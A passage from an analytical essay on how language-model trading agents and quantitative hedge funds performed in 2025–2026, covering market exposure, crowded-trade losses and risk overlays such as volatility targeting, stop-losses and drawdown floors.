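| Grok 4 | Often short | Few trades, long holding periods | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | Often short | Smaller positions, lowest stated confidence | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian News' *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a larger loss for GPT-5, at more than 62%. Nof1's write-up doesn't give average leverage or beta for any model, but it describes Qwen's positions as often several times the size of GPT-5's and Gemini's.

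Neither long bias nor position size alone explains these results. Claude rarely took short positions and lost 42%, but the three models that often did lost more. Qwen took the largest positions and won.

The standings also changed quickly. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported that DeepSeek had $22,031 and Qwen $18,014 after nine days, about halfway through the 17-day contest. DeepSeek would have looked like a brilliant trader at that point, but by the end it had lost 52% of that balance, and Qwen had lost 32% of its own.

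Chance can easily produce returns of this size. If the crypto market's daily volatility is 2.5%, an account with a constant exposure of 3 has a volatility of 7.5% a day, or about 31% over 17 days. Qwen's 22% gain is less than one standard deviation. Nof1 warns that a single run can't identify the best trading model, and it planned a second season with more statistical rigor.

### Two fleets with user-set limits

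Alpha Arena gave six accounts the same mandate, whereas *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on thousands of agents whose users set the limits. The researchers' company, DX Research Group, ran two systems between February and August 2026. In both, users adjusted five sliders (trading frequency, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification) and could add a strategy in their own words.

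The first system, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days with real money. All 3,505 accounts used the same Qwen model to trade 12 memecoins, tokens whose value depends mostly on their popularity. The agents could only buy, sell or wait, so they could not use leverage or bet on a price fall. The median account ended with about 49% of its starting value, and 16% made a profit. Users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, which suggests that larger accounts lost a much smaller share of their value. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling a token at an unchanged price lost about 4.5%.

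These agents often held the same tokens. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought one token, FEET, within an hour. The average overlap between two portfolios, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number either held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over the three weeks. Thousands of accounts running one model therefore provide far fewer independent tests than the number of accounts suggests.

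The second system, DXAP, traded perpetual futures on about 100 assets from June to August. Most of its accounts held $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Six users traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. The simulated accounts would probably have done worse with real money, because the simulation charged no funding payments (the regular transfers between long and short traders), assumed that large orders did not move prices, and liquidated positions later than the real exchange would.

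Users largely determined how much leverage their agents took. Each step on the risk slider raised leverage by 0.425, or about 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. When users specified leverage in their instructions, the agents followed it closely (rank correlation 0.84). Differences between agents, including their users' settings, explained 60% of the variation in leverage, far more than any market condition Barton and colleagues measured.

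The agents' choice of assets depended partly on which ones the screen displayed. Each agent saw a list of the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded assets. These made up 47% of purchases and short sales, compared with about 9% if the agents had picked at random. The third-ranked gainer was traded 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was otherwise similar but not on the list. The display therefore created part of the apparent preference for momentum, and the trades alone could overstate how much of it came from the model.

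About 78% of DXAP's positions were long, compared with 60% for a matched sample of ordinary Hyperliquid traders. The users' strategies, the list of gainers and the model's own bias could each have contributed to the higher share, but Barton and colleagues don't separate their effects.

### High leverage with little exposure

The typical DXAP agent seems to have had a beta well below one to the crypto market. The median position had 5 times leverage, but the agents put up little margin. Median exposure was 0.096 times the account's value, so a typical account would lose about 1% if the asset fell 10%. Even a $5,000 position, a typical size in the longer record, is half of a $10,000 account. An agent with several positions could have had more exposure. Claude's Alpha Arena account, by contrast, had large positions and large total exposure.

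High leverage still caused losses, because the agents didn't reduce it in volatile markets. Barton and colleagues divided 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the asset's volatility over the previous 24 hours.

| Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
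| 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

At 5 times leverage, the simulation liquidated a long position after a fall of about 20%. In the calmest group, hourly volatility was 0.31%, or about 1.5% a day, so that fall was 13 times a typical daily move. In the most volatile group, it was only 2.3 times that group's typical daily move. When Barton and colleagues left out the liquidated positions, median returns still worsened with volatility, from −0.09% to −0.54%.

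Only 205 of the 6,400 positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents with a momentum strategy and the highest trading frequency held about 11% of positions but had 62% of the liquidations, while momentum agents at lower frequencies had none in 411 positions. Asking the model to state how far the price was from liquidation did not help. Positions where it did so were liquidated more often (5.8% against 1.2%), probably because the model mentioned the distance when it was already taking more risk.

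A fixed rule that closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoided liquidations. Barton and colleagues tested 16 exit rules, and none would have made the fleet profitable. The fleet lost $217,000 by late July at a standard fee, and would have lost $148,000 with no fees.

Barton and colleagues break down their results by only one market condition, volatility. They report no betas and don't separate rising markets from falling ones, so it's impossible to tell from their results how much of the loss came from being mostly long.

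### Mandates that favour short positions

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, analyse 2,627 positions by four trading agents at their company, Hygentra, from February to August 2026. The market fell 29% in that time and then recovered. Only 18% of the positions involved real orders. People set each agent's strategy and risk rules, including a limit of five open positions, and the model chose trades within them.

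About 58% of these agents' positions were short, so they had no long bias. The most profitable agent followed a reversal strategy, was short 76% of the time and gained an average of 0.84% per trade. The momentum agent was short 58% of the time and lost an average of 0.04% per trade. The period included a 29% fall, so some of the reversal agent's profit could have come from negative market exposure, just as a long-only model profits in a rally. The per-trade averages aren't enough to tell, because they leave out how much capital each position used.

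### What a short record can measure

Chance can affect these trading records more than the differences they are used to measure. Barton and colleagues gave groups of agents identical instructions but found a gap of about $3,500 between their results. In another comparison, moving an identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of $88 into a gain of $21. After checking which days each group had traded, they also withdrew two claims that particular groups were profitable.

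Having thousands of trades doesn't solve this problem, because positions opened on the same day are exposed to the same market moves. Treating them as independent made Barton and colleagues' margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow.

Very high Sharpe ratios deserve the same caution. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents for two months on live prices with simulated portfolios. The best agent on Tesla shares returned 41% with an annualised Sharpe ratio of 6.47, while simply holding Tesla returned 47% with a ratio of 6.00. The standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio measured over two months is about 2.4, so the agent's lead of 0.47 is negligible.

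Beta takes much less time to measure than alpha. With n days of returns, its standard error is approximately

σ_ε / (σ_m × √n)

where σ_ε is the volatility of the returns that the market doesn't explain and σ_m is the market's volatility. If the two are equal, 69 days of data give a standard error of 0.12 and 17 days give 0.24, enough to tell a beta of 3 from a beta of 1 if exposure stays fairly steady. If both volatilities are 50% a year, chance alone would shift the account's return by about 22 percentage points over the same 69 days, which would hide almost any realistic alpha.

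Alpha Arena's trades are on a public exchange, where outsiders can check them. Anyone with the position data could calculate each model's exposure minute by minute instead of estimating it from returns.

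## Losses shared by quantitative hedge funds in 2025 and 2026

Hedge funds' positions are private, unlike those of the models in Alpha Arena. Most of what outsiders know about the funds' losses comes from prime brokers, the bank divisions that lend hedge funds money and shares. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley send clients estimates of average returns, which reporters often obtain.

The banks group equity funds by how they choose trades. Stock pickers, also called fundamental long/short funds, rely on people who study companies. Systematic or quantitative funds ("quants") trade by algorithm, either a fixed formula or a machine-learned model. Multi-strategy funds divide their capital among many teams of either kind. Public data rarely show how much of a quant fund's trading is machine-learned, so these losses are only indirect evidence about learned allocators. They are better evidence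 that portfolios with little exposure to the index can still share a hidden exposure to something else.

### How separate funds come to lose together

Quant funds use much the same prices, company accounts and analysts' forecasts, and they search the same history for patterns that made money. Funds working independently can therefore end up buying and shorting the same shares, which traders call crowding.

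A regression on the index won't detect this. Suppose two funds each earn

r = f + e

where f is the return on the positions they share and e is the return on positions of their own. If f is unrelated to the index, both funds have a beta of zero. The correlation between them is

σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_e²)

If the shared part of each fund's returns has a monthly volatility of 1% and the rest has a volatility of 2%, the two funds' correlation is 0.2, and an investor who owns both seems well diversified. If the volatility of the shared part jumps to 4%, the correlation rises to 0.8.

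Leverage is one reason a fund's losses can jump. A fund with $100 of capital that has bought $200 of shares and shorted another $200 has $4 of positions per dollar of capital. Suppose another fund with the same positions takes a loss elsewhere and has to raise cash. It sells the shares it owns, which fall 2%, and buys back the ones it shorted, which rise 2%. The first fund loses $8, or 8% of its capital, while an index containing both groups of shares doesn't move.

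The first fund loses $4 on its longs and $4 on its shorts, or 8% of its capital. It now has $196 long and $204 short on $92 of capital, so its leverage has risen to 4.35. To get back to four, it must sell $12 of its longs and buy back $20 of its shorts. Those trades push the longs' prices further down and the shorts' prices further up, which hurts every other fund with these positions.

The table shows what happens to a group of such funds if prices move another 0.125% against them for every 1% of the shared positions they close.

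| Round | Price move against the funds | Loss of capital | Capital left | Positions closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 8% | $92.0 | 8% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | $88.3 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2% | $86.6 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 1% | $85.7 | 1% |
| All rounds | 4% | 15% | $84.8 | 15% |

If L is leverage and k is the price move caused by closing 1% of the positions, then

total price move = first move / (1 − k × L)

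Here k × L is 0.5, so forced trading doubles the original move. At a leverage of two, the total move would be 2.7% and the loss about 5%, roughly a third of the loss at the leverage of four used here. At a leverage of eight, k × L reaches one, and the funds would keep selling until they had closed all their positions or other investors stepped in.

Leverage of four times is realistic. JPMorgan assumes 450% for quant equity funds, the highest of any strategy it tracks, according to *Hedge funds' 2026 gains dented by tech trades in July, JPMorgan says* (Mackenzie and Herbst-Bayliss, 2026). If a lender closes all of a fund's positions at the low, the fund misses any recovery, as happens when a crypto position is liquidated.

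### August 2007

The best-known case was the week of 6 August 2007, when several quantitative long/short funds had unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, combined hedge-fund return data with simulations of one long/short strategy. They hypothesise that the losses began with the rapid sale of at least one large market-neutral portfolio and then spread to other funds. In their account, the seller was probably a multi-strategy fund or a bank's trading desk that had to meet a margin call or cut risk.

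In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data to date the selling. Their simulations suggest a brief burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the open until 1 p.m. Funds had been reducing leverage since July. From 8 August, market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, temporarily withdrew capital. In the formula above, having fewer willing buyers raises k, so the same forced sale moves prices further.

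Khandani and Lo inferred all this from prices and simulated portfolios, and they call their account a conjecture. Nobody has published the trades of the fund that supposedly sold first.

### Summer 2025: losses in a rising market

From 1 June to 25 July 2025, US shares rose about 8%, while quant equity managers lost 4.2% by Goldman Sachs' estimate. In *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), the index provider MSCI looked for the cause. Its analysts had no data on the funds' holdings, so they studied which kinds of shares had moved.

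Shares with high betas, high volatility and heavy trading did well, as did those that many investors had shorted. Profitable companies and recent winners lagged. The beta factor, the return from owning high-beta shares rather than low-beta ones, gained about 2.5% a month. These returns were roughly two or more times what MSCI's risk model had forecast.

The losses suggest that the funds owned steady, profitable companies and shorted volatile, unprofitable ones. Even with equal dollars long and short, some of them may simply have had a slightly negative beta in a rising market. A fund with hidden high beta would have profited instead.

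MSCI also found losses that a standard factor model would miss. Such a model adds up the effects of a share's characteristics one at a time. If heavy shorting adds 2% to a share's return and high volatility adds 3%, the model predicts a 5% gain for a share with both. If the share instead gains 8%, a fund that shorted it and hedged each factor separately would still lose the other 3%. MSCI observed this kind of interaction for every factor it examined, including volatility, among the most heavily shorted fifth of US shares. Nearly half of those shares were also highly volatile.

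The evidence that funds were closing crowded positions is weaker. Shares that the same investors trade tend to move together, and MSCI's measure of this co-movement fell during the period, as one would expect if funds were closing these positions. But the measure covers only the latest 63 trading days, so the turbulent days of early April 2025, after the US tariff announcement, dropped out of it in early July. This may have caused some of the decline.

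The losses were also partly temporary. On 23 July, Goldman Sachs estimated that quant funds were down 3.6% for the month but up 8.3% for the year, according to Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025). They finished July down about 2%, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). Heavily shorted shares gave back their gains in the same week, which is easier to explain by funds' positions than by company news. Hedgeweek reported that stock pickers gained nearly 1.5% in July, so the losing positions were mainly those of quant funds.

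Smaller episodes followed. Nell Mackenzie of Reuters reported in October 2025 that systematic funds had lost money every day so far that month, about 1.8% in four trading days, as they rushed to exit the same trades. UBS estimated that US-focused quants lost about 2.8% in the first two weeks of January 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds see worst drawdown since October as crowded trades unwind* (2026).

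### MSCI's machine-learning factor

MSCI argues that machine learning can exploit the kind of interaction that hurt quants in 2025. MSCI's *Transparency and Insights into Nonlinear Factor Effects Through Market Regimes* (2026) describes a machine-learning factor in the firm's risk models. Neural networks use each share's exposures to 22 style factors and its recent specific return (the part that the ordinary factors don't explain) to predict its next specific return. The factor combines 18 of these networks, trained on windows of two to six years.

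MSCI trained a simpler model, a random forest, to find out what the networks had learned. The forest's four inputs were momentum, volatility, trading activity and last month's specific return. Over about 25 years, its information ratio was 2.0, close to the original factor's 2.3. MSCI then used a method called SHAP to split each prediction into contributions from the four inputs.

At the end of 2000, the forest favoured shares with either very high or very low momentum, a pattern no linear model can represent. It also predicted that unusually large specific returns would reverse and that very volatile or heavily traded shares would do badly. By the end of 2025, volatility and trading activity had become more important and momentum less so, and the forest predicted poor returns for shares with high volatility, trading activity or recent specific returns.

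Volatile and heavily traded shares rallied in the summer of 2025, particularly those that many investors had shorted. A fund using a signal like this could easily have been short those shares. MSCI doesn't give the factor's return for those two months, so it is unknown whether the networks avoided the losses or added to them. Retraining would have helped only slowly, because the forest learns from five years of monthly data and two bad months are only a thirtieth of that.

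The factor has also become less profitable, with an information ratio of 1.4 over the last five years. This could be because more investors have learned the same patterns from the same data, but MSCI doesn't test this. The factor is MSCI's own signal, so its returns aren't evidence of how much hedge funds use machine learning.

### Three days in 2026

In 2026, the losses spread beyond quantitative funds. By Goldman Sachs' figures, stock pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy funds never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day between the Covid crash and the end of 2025. In 2026 they did so three times, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to AsiaOne's *Global hedge funds hammered by AI selloff this week* (2026).

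The table lists those days alongside some longer periods. All the figures are Goldman Sachs estimates except those for the whole of July, which are JPMorgan's.

| Period in 2026 | Stock pickers | Systematic | Multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February, first estimate | −0.84% | −0.76% | −1.9% (share portfolios) |
| 22 June to 8 July | −2.2% | about −3% | not given |
| 28 July | worse than −0.8% | worse than −0.8% | worse than −0.8% |
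| July | −9.4% (Asia-Pacific only) | −5% | −2.2% |
| 15 October | −0.9% | about −1% | about −1% |
| October | −3.5% | −3.6% | not given |

The 0.8% threshold makes the pattern look slightly clearer than it is. The first estimate of systematic funds' loss on 4 February, which Mackenzie reported the next day, was 0.76%, so that day meets the threshold only on Goldman Sachs' later figures.

More volatile markets would also produce more such days without any increase in crowding. If a group's daily volatility is 0.3%, a loss of at least 0.8% should occur on about one day in 250. At 0.6%, it should occur on about one day in 11. The three days are good evidence that the groups shared some exposure, but weaker evidence that they shared more than in earlier years.

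### Momentum and AI stocks

Momentum was a common factor in the funds' losses. On 4 February, investors moved out of technology shares and into defensive ones such as Walmart, after Anthropic released an AI tool for legal work. Goldman Sachs called the move a momentum selloff. JPMorgan also attributed July's losses to momentum.

By then, betting on momentum had become much the same as betting on AI. MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026) reports that an index of AI hardware companies gained about 106% from the start of the year to 22 June, then lost about 20% in five weeks while AI software application stocks rose about 11%. Hardware, data centres and energy suppliers, which had led the rally, were the only parts of the AI industry with positive momentum.

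These shares also had high betas. MSCI's beta factor fell 6.4% in the US and 7.4% in Korea over those five weeks. Momentum investors hold low-beta shares after a crash and high-beta shares after a long rally led by volatile shares, so a fund's beta can rise without its managers deciding to take more market risk. Few funds publish enough data for an outsider to check whether this happened.

Mackenzie and Cooper, in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, reported that systematic funds' gain for the year shrank from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% about two weeks later. Goldman Sachs traced the losses to bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market. Stock pickers lost money as their AI shares fell, so the two groups may have had similar losses for different reasons.

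Quantitative funds diverged most clearly from the index on a Wednesday in August. Systematic funds were down about 1.4% by early afternoon, their worst day in more than two years, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds hit two-year performance low*. Morgan Stanley's momentum index fell more than 4% while the S&P 500 rose, a combination that had not occurred in at least five years. A fund with a beta of zero and a momentum slope of 0.35 would have lost 1.4% that day.

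Goldman Sachs' *At the Half* (2026) estimates that AI exposure produced almost 85% of stock pickers' gross alpha in the first half of 2026, but much less of the alpha of quants and multi-manager funds. Adding an AI-stock factor to the regression might reclassify most of the stock pickers' alpha as factor exposure. They may still have needed skill to choose that exposure early and to move, as Goldman Sachs describes, from chip makers to data centres and then to memory chips.

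Leverage turned modest price moves into large losses. The average quant equity fund lost 5% of its capital in July. At the leverage JPMorgan assumed, a fund would lose that much if its positions lost only about 1.1% of their value.

### October and November

On 15 October, Korea's main share index fell 8% and AI shares were under pressure worldwide. Hedge funds were selling shares they owned and buying back shares they had shorted, though Goldman Sachs estimated that they had done twice as much of this the day before. Bruno Schneller of Erlen Capital Management, which invests in hedge funds, told reporters that much of the industry had been "trading the same underlying theme, even when portfolios look very different on paper".

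October was the first month since Goldman Sachs' records began in 2016 in which stock pickers and systematic funds both lost more than 3%, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*. How much of the stock pickers' 3.5% loss came from market exposure depends on the index used. Global shares fell about 1% and the Nasdaq fell 7%, according to UBS figures in Hedgeweek's *AI selloff hits equity hedge funds as UBS favours market-neutral strategies*. A beta of 0.5 would account for about half a percentage point of the loss if measured against global shares, and all of it if measured against the Nasdaq.

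Some portfolios lost on both their longs and their shorts, as would be expected from forced selling by similar funds. However, UBS attributes October's losses mainly to worries about AI spending and regards July as the more technical episode. News and forced selling can also both contribute, since bad news often causes the first loss.

Hedge funds of all kinds lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November, their worst week since April 2025, and were down about 4% for the month so far, according to JPMorgan figures in Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. The Nasdaq Composite fell 10% that week, so an average beta of about 0.3 to that index would be enough to account for the loss. That is substantial market exposure for an industry that sells diversification, but it is far below a beta of one.

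### Funds that still made money

Most of these losses reduced large earlier gains. On 15 October, after losing 2.9% in a week, stock pickers were still up 14.3% for the year. Hedge funds returned 11.8% on average in 2025, and quant strategies did especially well over the previous five years, according to a January survey by Goldman Sachs (2026).

These gains show that the average fund could bear the losses. They are weaker evidence against a hidden bet on AI shares, because a fund that owns those shares should make a lot of money while they rise. Asia-focused stock pickers were up more than 40% for the year in late June and had lost over half of that gain by mid-October.

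Differences between funds' returns are stronger contrary evidence. In October, Balyasny lost 3.4% and Millennium 2.3%, but Citadel's main fund gained 1.7%, DE Shaw's 0.7% and Quantedge 7.2%, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*. DE Shaw and Quantedge rely heavily on quantitative models and were up 16% and 60% for the year. In November, Citadel, Millennium and Point72 all made money, according to Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains amid November market selloff*.

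The averages also depend on who compiles them. Goldman Sachs put the July loss for Asia-focused stock pickers at 18.6% by the 28th (Hedgeweek, *Asia long-short hedge funds on course for worst monthly losses, says Goldman*, 2026), about twice JPMorgan's 9.4% for the full month. The data firm HFR put the July loss for multi-manager funds, which are similar to multi-strategy funds, at only 0.4% (*Technology Hedge Funds Suffer Worst Decline Since 2008*), compared with JPMorgan's 2.2% for the multi-strategy group. The samples differ, and the dates may too. These gaps make it risky to read much into a difference of one or two percentage points between stock pickers and quants.

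## Volatility targets, cash floors and drawdown limits

A risk overlay, a rule that limits or scales positions after a model has chosen them, is one way to contain losses like those of the quant funds in 2026. It doesn't require a forecast of returns, so an investor can add one to a neural network, a language model or an index fund. Many overlays react to past losses or volatility, and how well they work depends on what the market does next.

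### Five rules in three markets

Volatility targeting tries to keep the size of a portfolio's swings constant:

position = target volatility / estimated volatility, up to a cap

With a volatility target of 10%, a volatility estimate of 20% halves the position. An estimate of 5% would double it, which requires borrowing, so the cap is needed to limit leverage.

A beta hedge keeps the model's holdings and sells an amount of an index equal to the portfolio's value times its estimated beta. A $100 portfolio with an estimated beta of 1.2 sells $120 of index futures. If the true beta is 1.4, the hedged portfolio still has a beta of 0.2. The hedge removes the market's gains as well as its losses, so a portfolio with no alpha earns roughly the return on cash, minus costs.

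The stop-loss used here sells a holding once it is 8% below its purchase price. A cash floor keeps at least a fixed share of the portfolio in cash. A drawdown limit reduces exposure as the portfolio approaches the largest loss its owner will accept. One version, constant-proportion portfolio insurance, uses

amount in the index = m × (portfolio value − floor)

With a $100 portfolio, a floor of $80 and m = 4, the investor holds $80 of the index. The holding shrinks to $40 if the portfolio falls to $90, and to zero if the portfolio falls to $80.

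The table applies these rules to an index that falls 20%. In the slow fall, the index loses 0.22% a day for 100 days. In the crash, it loses 20% in one day. In the last column, it crashes and then recovers fully over ten days. All trades happen at the close, trading is free and cash earns nothing. The volatility rule estimates volatility from the past 20 days, starting from 10%, and caps the position at 100%.

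| Overlay | Net exposure at start | Slow fall | One-day crash | Crash, then rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | −20% | −20% | 0% |
| 10% volatility target | 100% | −20% | −20% | −17.5% |
| 8% stop-loss, no buying back | 100% | −8% | −20% | −20% |
| 50% in cash | 50% | −10.6% | −10% | +0.7% |
| Floor at 80, m = 4 | 80% | −11.8% | −16% | −10.5% |
| Beta hedge, β̂ too low by 0.2 | 20% | −4.4% | −4% | +0.4% |

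Volatility targeting doesn't help in either fall. Volatility in the slow fall is only 3.5% a year, so without the cap the rule would raise the position to almost three times capital as prices fell. Real declines are usually more volatile, and if estimated volatility were 20% throughout, the rule would roughly halve the loss. After the crash, estimated volatility jumps to 72% and the position drops to 14% of capital, so the portfolio misses most of the rebound. But if the index fell another 20% over the next ten days, the portfolio would be down 22% rather than 36%.

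The stop-loss works best in the slow fall, when there is time to sell at about 92. In the crash, the price goes straight from 100 to 80, so there is no chance to sell near 92. The rule must also specify when to buy back. If it buys back once the index returns to 100, every dip below 92 in a range-bound market costs 8%. Five such dips cost 34%, even though the index ends where it began.

The cash position protects equally well against slow and sudden falls because it doesn't have to react to either, but it gives up half the gains in a rising market. A one-day fall of up to 1/m, here 25%, won't take the portfolio with the drawdown limit below its floor. After the crash, however, that portfolio has only $16 in the index, so it recovers slowly.

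### The dispute over volatility-managed portfolios

Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, argue that scaling positions by volatility does more than limit risk, and that it raises the return per unit of risk. Their rule divides by variance, the square of volatility:

managed return = (c / last month's variance) × this month's return

The constant c sets the overall size. If volatility doubles, the position falls to a quarter, where a volatility target would halve it.

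A standard result is that an investor who weighs average return μ against variance σ² should hold an amount proportional to μ/σ². If μ stayed the same when volatility rose, the best position would shrink in proportion to 1/σ². Moreira and Muir find that expected returns don't rise enough to offset higher volatility. They report that scaling positions by 1/σ² produces large alphas and higher Sharpe ratios for the market and several other factors, including momentum and value.

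In slides by Moreira and Muir (2015), scaling the market portfolio raised its Sharpe ratio from 0.42 to 0.51, with an alpha of 4.86% a year (standard error 1.56). The R² was 0.37, so the scaled portfolio had a correlation of about 0.61 with the unscaled market. Market exposure therefore accounts for about half of the scaled portfolio's return (0.61 × 0.42 / 0.51), and timing accounts for the rest.

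Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues (2020) tested volatility scaling on 103 equity strategies and found no systematic improvement in Sharpe ratios. They confirmed that scaled portfolios tend to have significantly positive alphas, but researchers disagree about whether an investor could have earned those alphas.

A positive alpha means that some mix of the scaled and unscaled portfolios would have beaten the unscaled one. For the market, Moreira and Muir's figures imply that the best mix had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.53. But the best proportions depend on averages over the whole sample, which nobody knew at the start. When Cederburg and colleagues chose the proportions using only past data, the mix generally did worse than simpler strategies, according to the abstract of *On the performance of volatility-managed portfolios*.

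Another objection is that the gains do not survive trading costs, as Barroso and Detzel found. *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal, 2024) cites that finding and proposes a portfolio of several factors in which the weight on each factor changes with market volatility. DeMiguel and colleagues find that it beats the same portfolio with fixed weights, even on new data and after costs. This result supports using volatility to choose among factors. It is weaker support for an overlay that only scales a finished portfolio up and down, which is closer to what Cederburg and colleagues tested.

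Momentum may be an exception. Wang and Yan summarise earlier research in which scaling by volatility nearly doubled momentum's Sharpe ratio and almost eliminated its crashes. One possible explanation is that momentum's worst losses come in periods that are already volatile, when a scaled position would be small.

### Newer tests and a hidden source of leverage

In *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach*, Alankar, Maymin and colleagues (2026) repeated Moreira and Muir's test on the S&P 500 from 2000 to January 2026. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.335 to 0.407. Most of the gain came from the decline of 2000–2004, when volatility stayed high while prices fell. From 2003 onwards, the ratio rose only from 0.471 to 0.488.

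The scaling constant in this test was 0.00124, which, given its size, probably applies to monthly variance. If so, the position equals 100% of capital when annual volatility is about 12%, and 400% when it is 6%. Without a cap, an overlay meant to control risk can therefore create a very high beta in a calm market, leaving the portfolio exposed to a sudden crash.

Alankar and colleagues also sorted days from 1990 to 2026 by the VIX, the option-based volatility index. Over the following month, the S&P 500 returned an annualised 23.4% after the most volatile fifth of days and 10.6% after the calmest fifth. The Sharpe ratios were almost the same, at 0.94 and 0.92.

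If the Sharpe ratio is the same in calm and volatile markets, μ is proportional to σ and the best position is proportional to 1/σ, which is ordinary volatility targeting rather than Moreira and Muir's rule. The benefit would be modest. Suppose the market spends half its time at 8.3% volatility and half at 22.4%, the levels that followed the calmest and most volatile days, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.93 in both. A constant position has an overall ratio of about 0.85, and a volatility target raises it to 0.93. The return gap between the two groups of days is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 25.8 percentage points.

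The evidence for smaller drawdowns is stronger than the evidence for higher Sharpe ratios. In *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (2026), scaling an equal-weighted share portfolio by forecast variance left its Sharpe ratio at 0.73 but cut the worst drawdown from 28% to 18%. About four points of that reduction came from taking less risk overall. An investor with 85% in the unscaled portfolio and the rest in cash would have had the same volatility as the scaled portfolio and about the same return, with a drawdown of roughly 24%. The remaining six points came from reducing exposure at the right time.

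*Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026) applies a 7% volatility target to portfolios of those three assets. The volatility-controlled versions had smoother paths through 2008 and 2020 than fixed-weight portfolios, and their volatility varied less from year to year. They traded much more, although the reported results include trading costs.

### A drawdown floor against constant leverage

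An investor who wants more return can borrow a constant amount to enlarge a portfolio, or hold more shares and cut back as losses approach a set limit. Alankar and colleagues compared these methods using US shares and bonds from December 2003 to February 2026. Their benchmark was 70% shares and 30% bonds.

Their drawdown policy starts fully invested in shares and sets its floor a fixed fraction below the portfolio's highest value of the past year. The policy moves money from shares into bonds as the portfolio approaches the floor, and back into shares as the gap widens. They set the floor so that the policy's worst one-year loss matched the benchmark's.

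| Policy | Return a year | Worst one-year fall |
|---|---|---|
| 70% shares, 30% bonds | 8.9% | 38% |
| The same portfolio, leveraged 1.23 times | 10.8% | 45% |
| Drawdown floor | 10.5% | 38% |
| Drawdown floor with faster buying back | 11.2% | 38% |
| Cut to 30% shares after a 20% loss, never restored | 5.6% | 30% |

Alankar and colleagues chose leverage of 1.23 so that the leveraged portfolio had the same volatility as the floor policy. The leveraged portfolio earned slightly more than the floor policy but lost more in its worst year. For an owner who cannot tolerate a loss above 38%, the floor policy was better in this sample.

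The floor's extra return came from greater market exposure, not skill. It held about 97% in shares on average, against the benchmark's 70%, and its Sharpe ratio was almost the same, at 0.540 against 0.543. The floor cut that exposure in bad periods, but whether this works depends heavily on the order of events. When Alankar and colleagues reshuffled blocks of the historical returns, the floor's advantage over the benchmark had a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.1 points a year.

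The version that buys shares back sooner once the VIX has dropped from its peak performed better in the reshuffled histories, by an average of 2.3 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.2. However, Alankar and colleagues tuned it to the recoveries after 2008 and 2020, and the reshuffled histories contain the same two recoveries. They say the result is not a forecast. All five work for Janus Henderson, which sells strategies of this kind.

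A long, slow decline would be a harder test. The floor depends on the highest value of the past year, so it moves down as older peaks drop out of the calculation. A portfolio could lose 15% a year for three years, or 39% in total, without ever losing more than 38% in one year. The sample begins after the 2000–2002 bear market, which would have been the natural test.

The last row of the table shows how much return an investor can lose by cutting risk with no plan for restoring it. Alankar and colleagues also calculated the effect of moving from 70% to 30% in shares at the bottom of the market. Over the next 12 months, the investor earned 25.5% instead of 50.9% after the 2008 crisis, 22.3% instead of 52.0% after the 2020 crash, and 7.5% instead of 16.3% after the 2022 decline. These are worst cases, since nobody knows the bottom in advance, but a loss-triggered rule is most likely to have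 cut exposure by the time the market reaches it.

### Risk rules in a language model's prompt

An operator can write the overlay into a language-model agent's prompt. Wang tested this with rta-bench-1, the benchmark whose agents sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash and bought back late. The runs used the same nine stocks and index funds as the borrowing test, without real names or dates.

A pilot added four rules at once: at most 25% of the portfolio in any stock, at least 30% in cash when the market label was "uncertain" or "risk-off", an 8% stop-loss, and a preference for stocks above their 200-day average price. Three models each traded the three periods once with the standard prompt and once with the rules. The runs with the rules did better in eight of nine pairs, and their returns were 7.3 points higher on average (95% interval −0.7 to 14.5).

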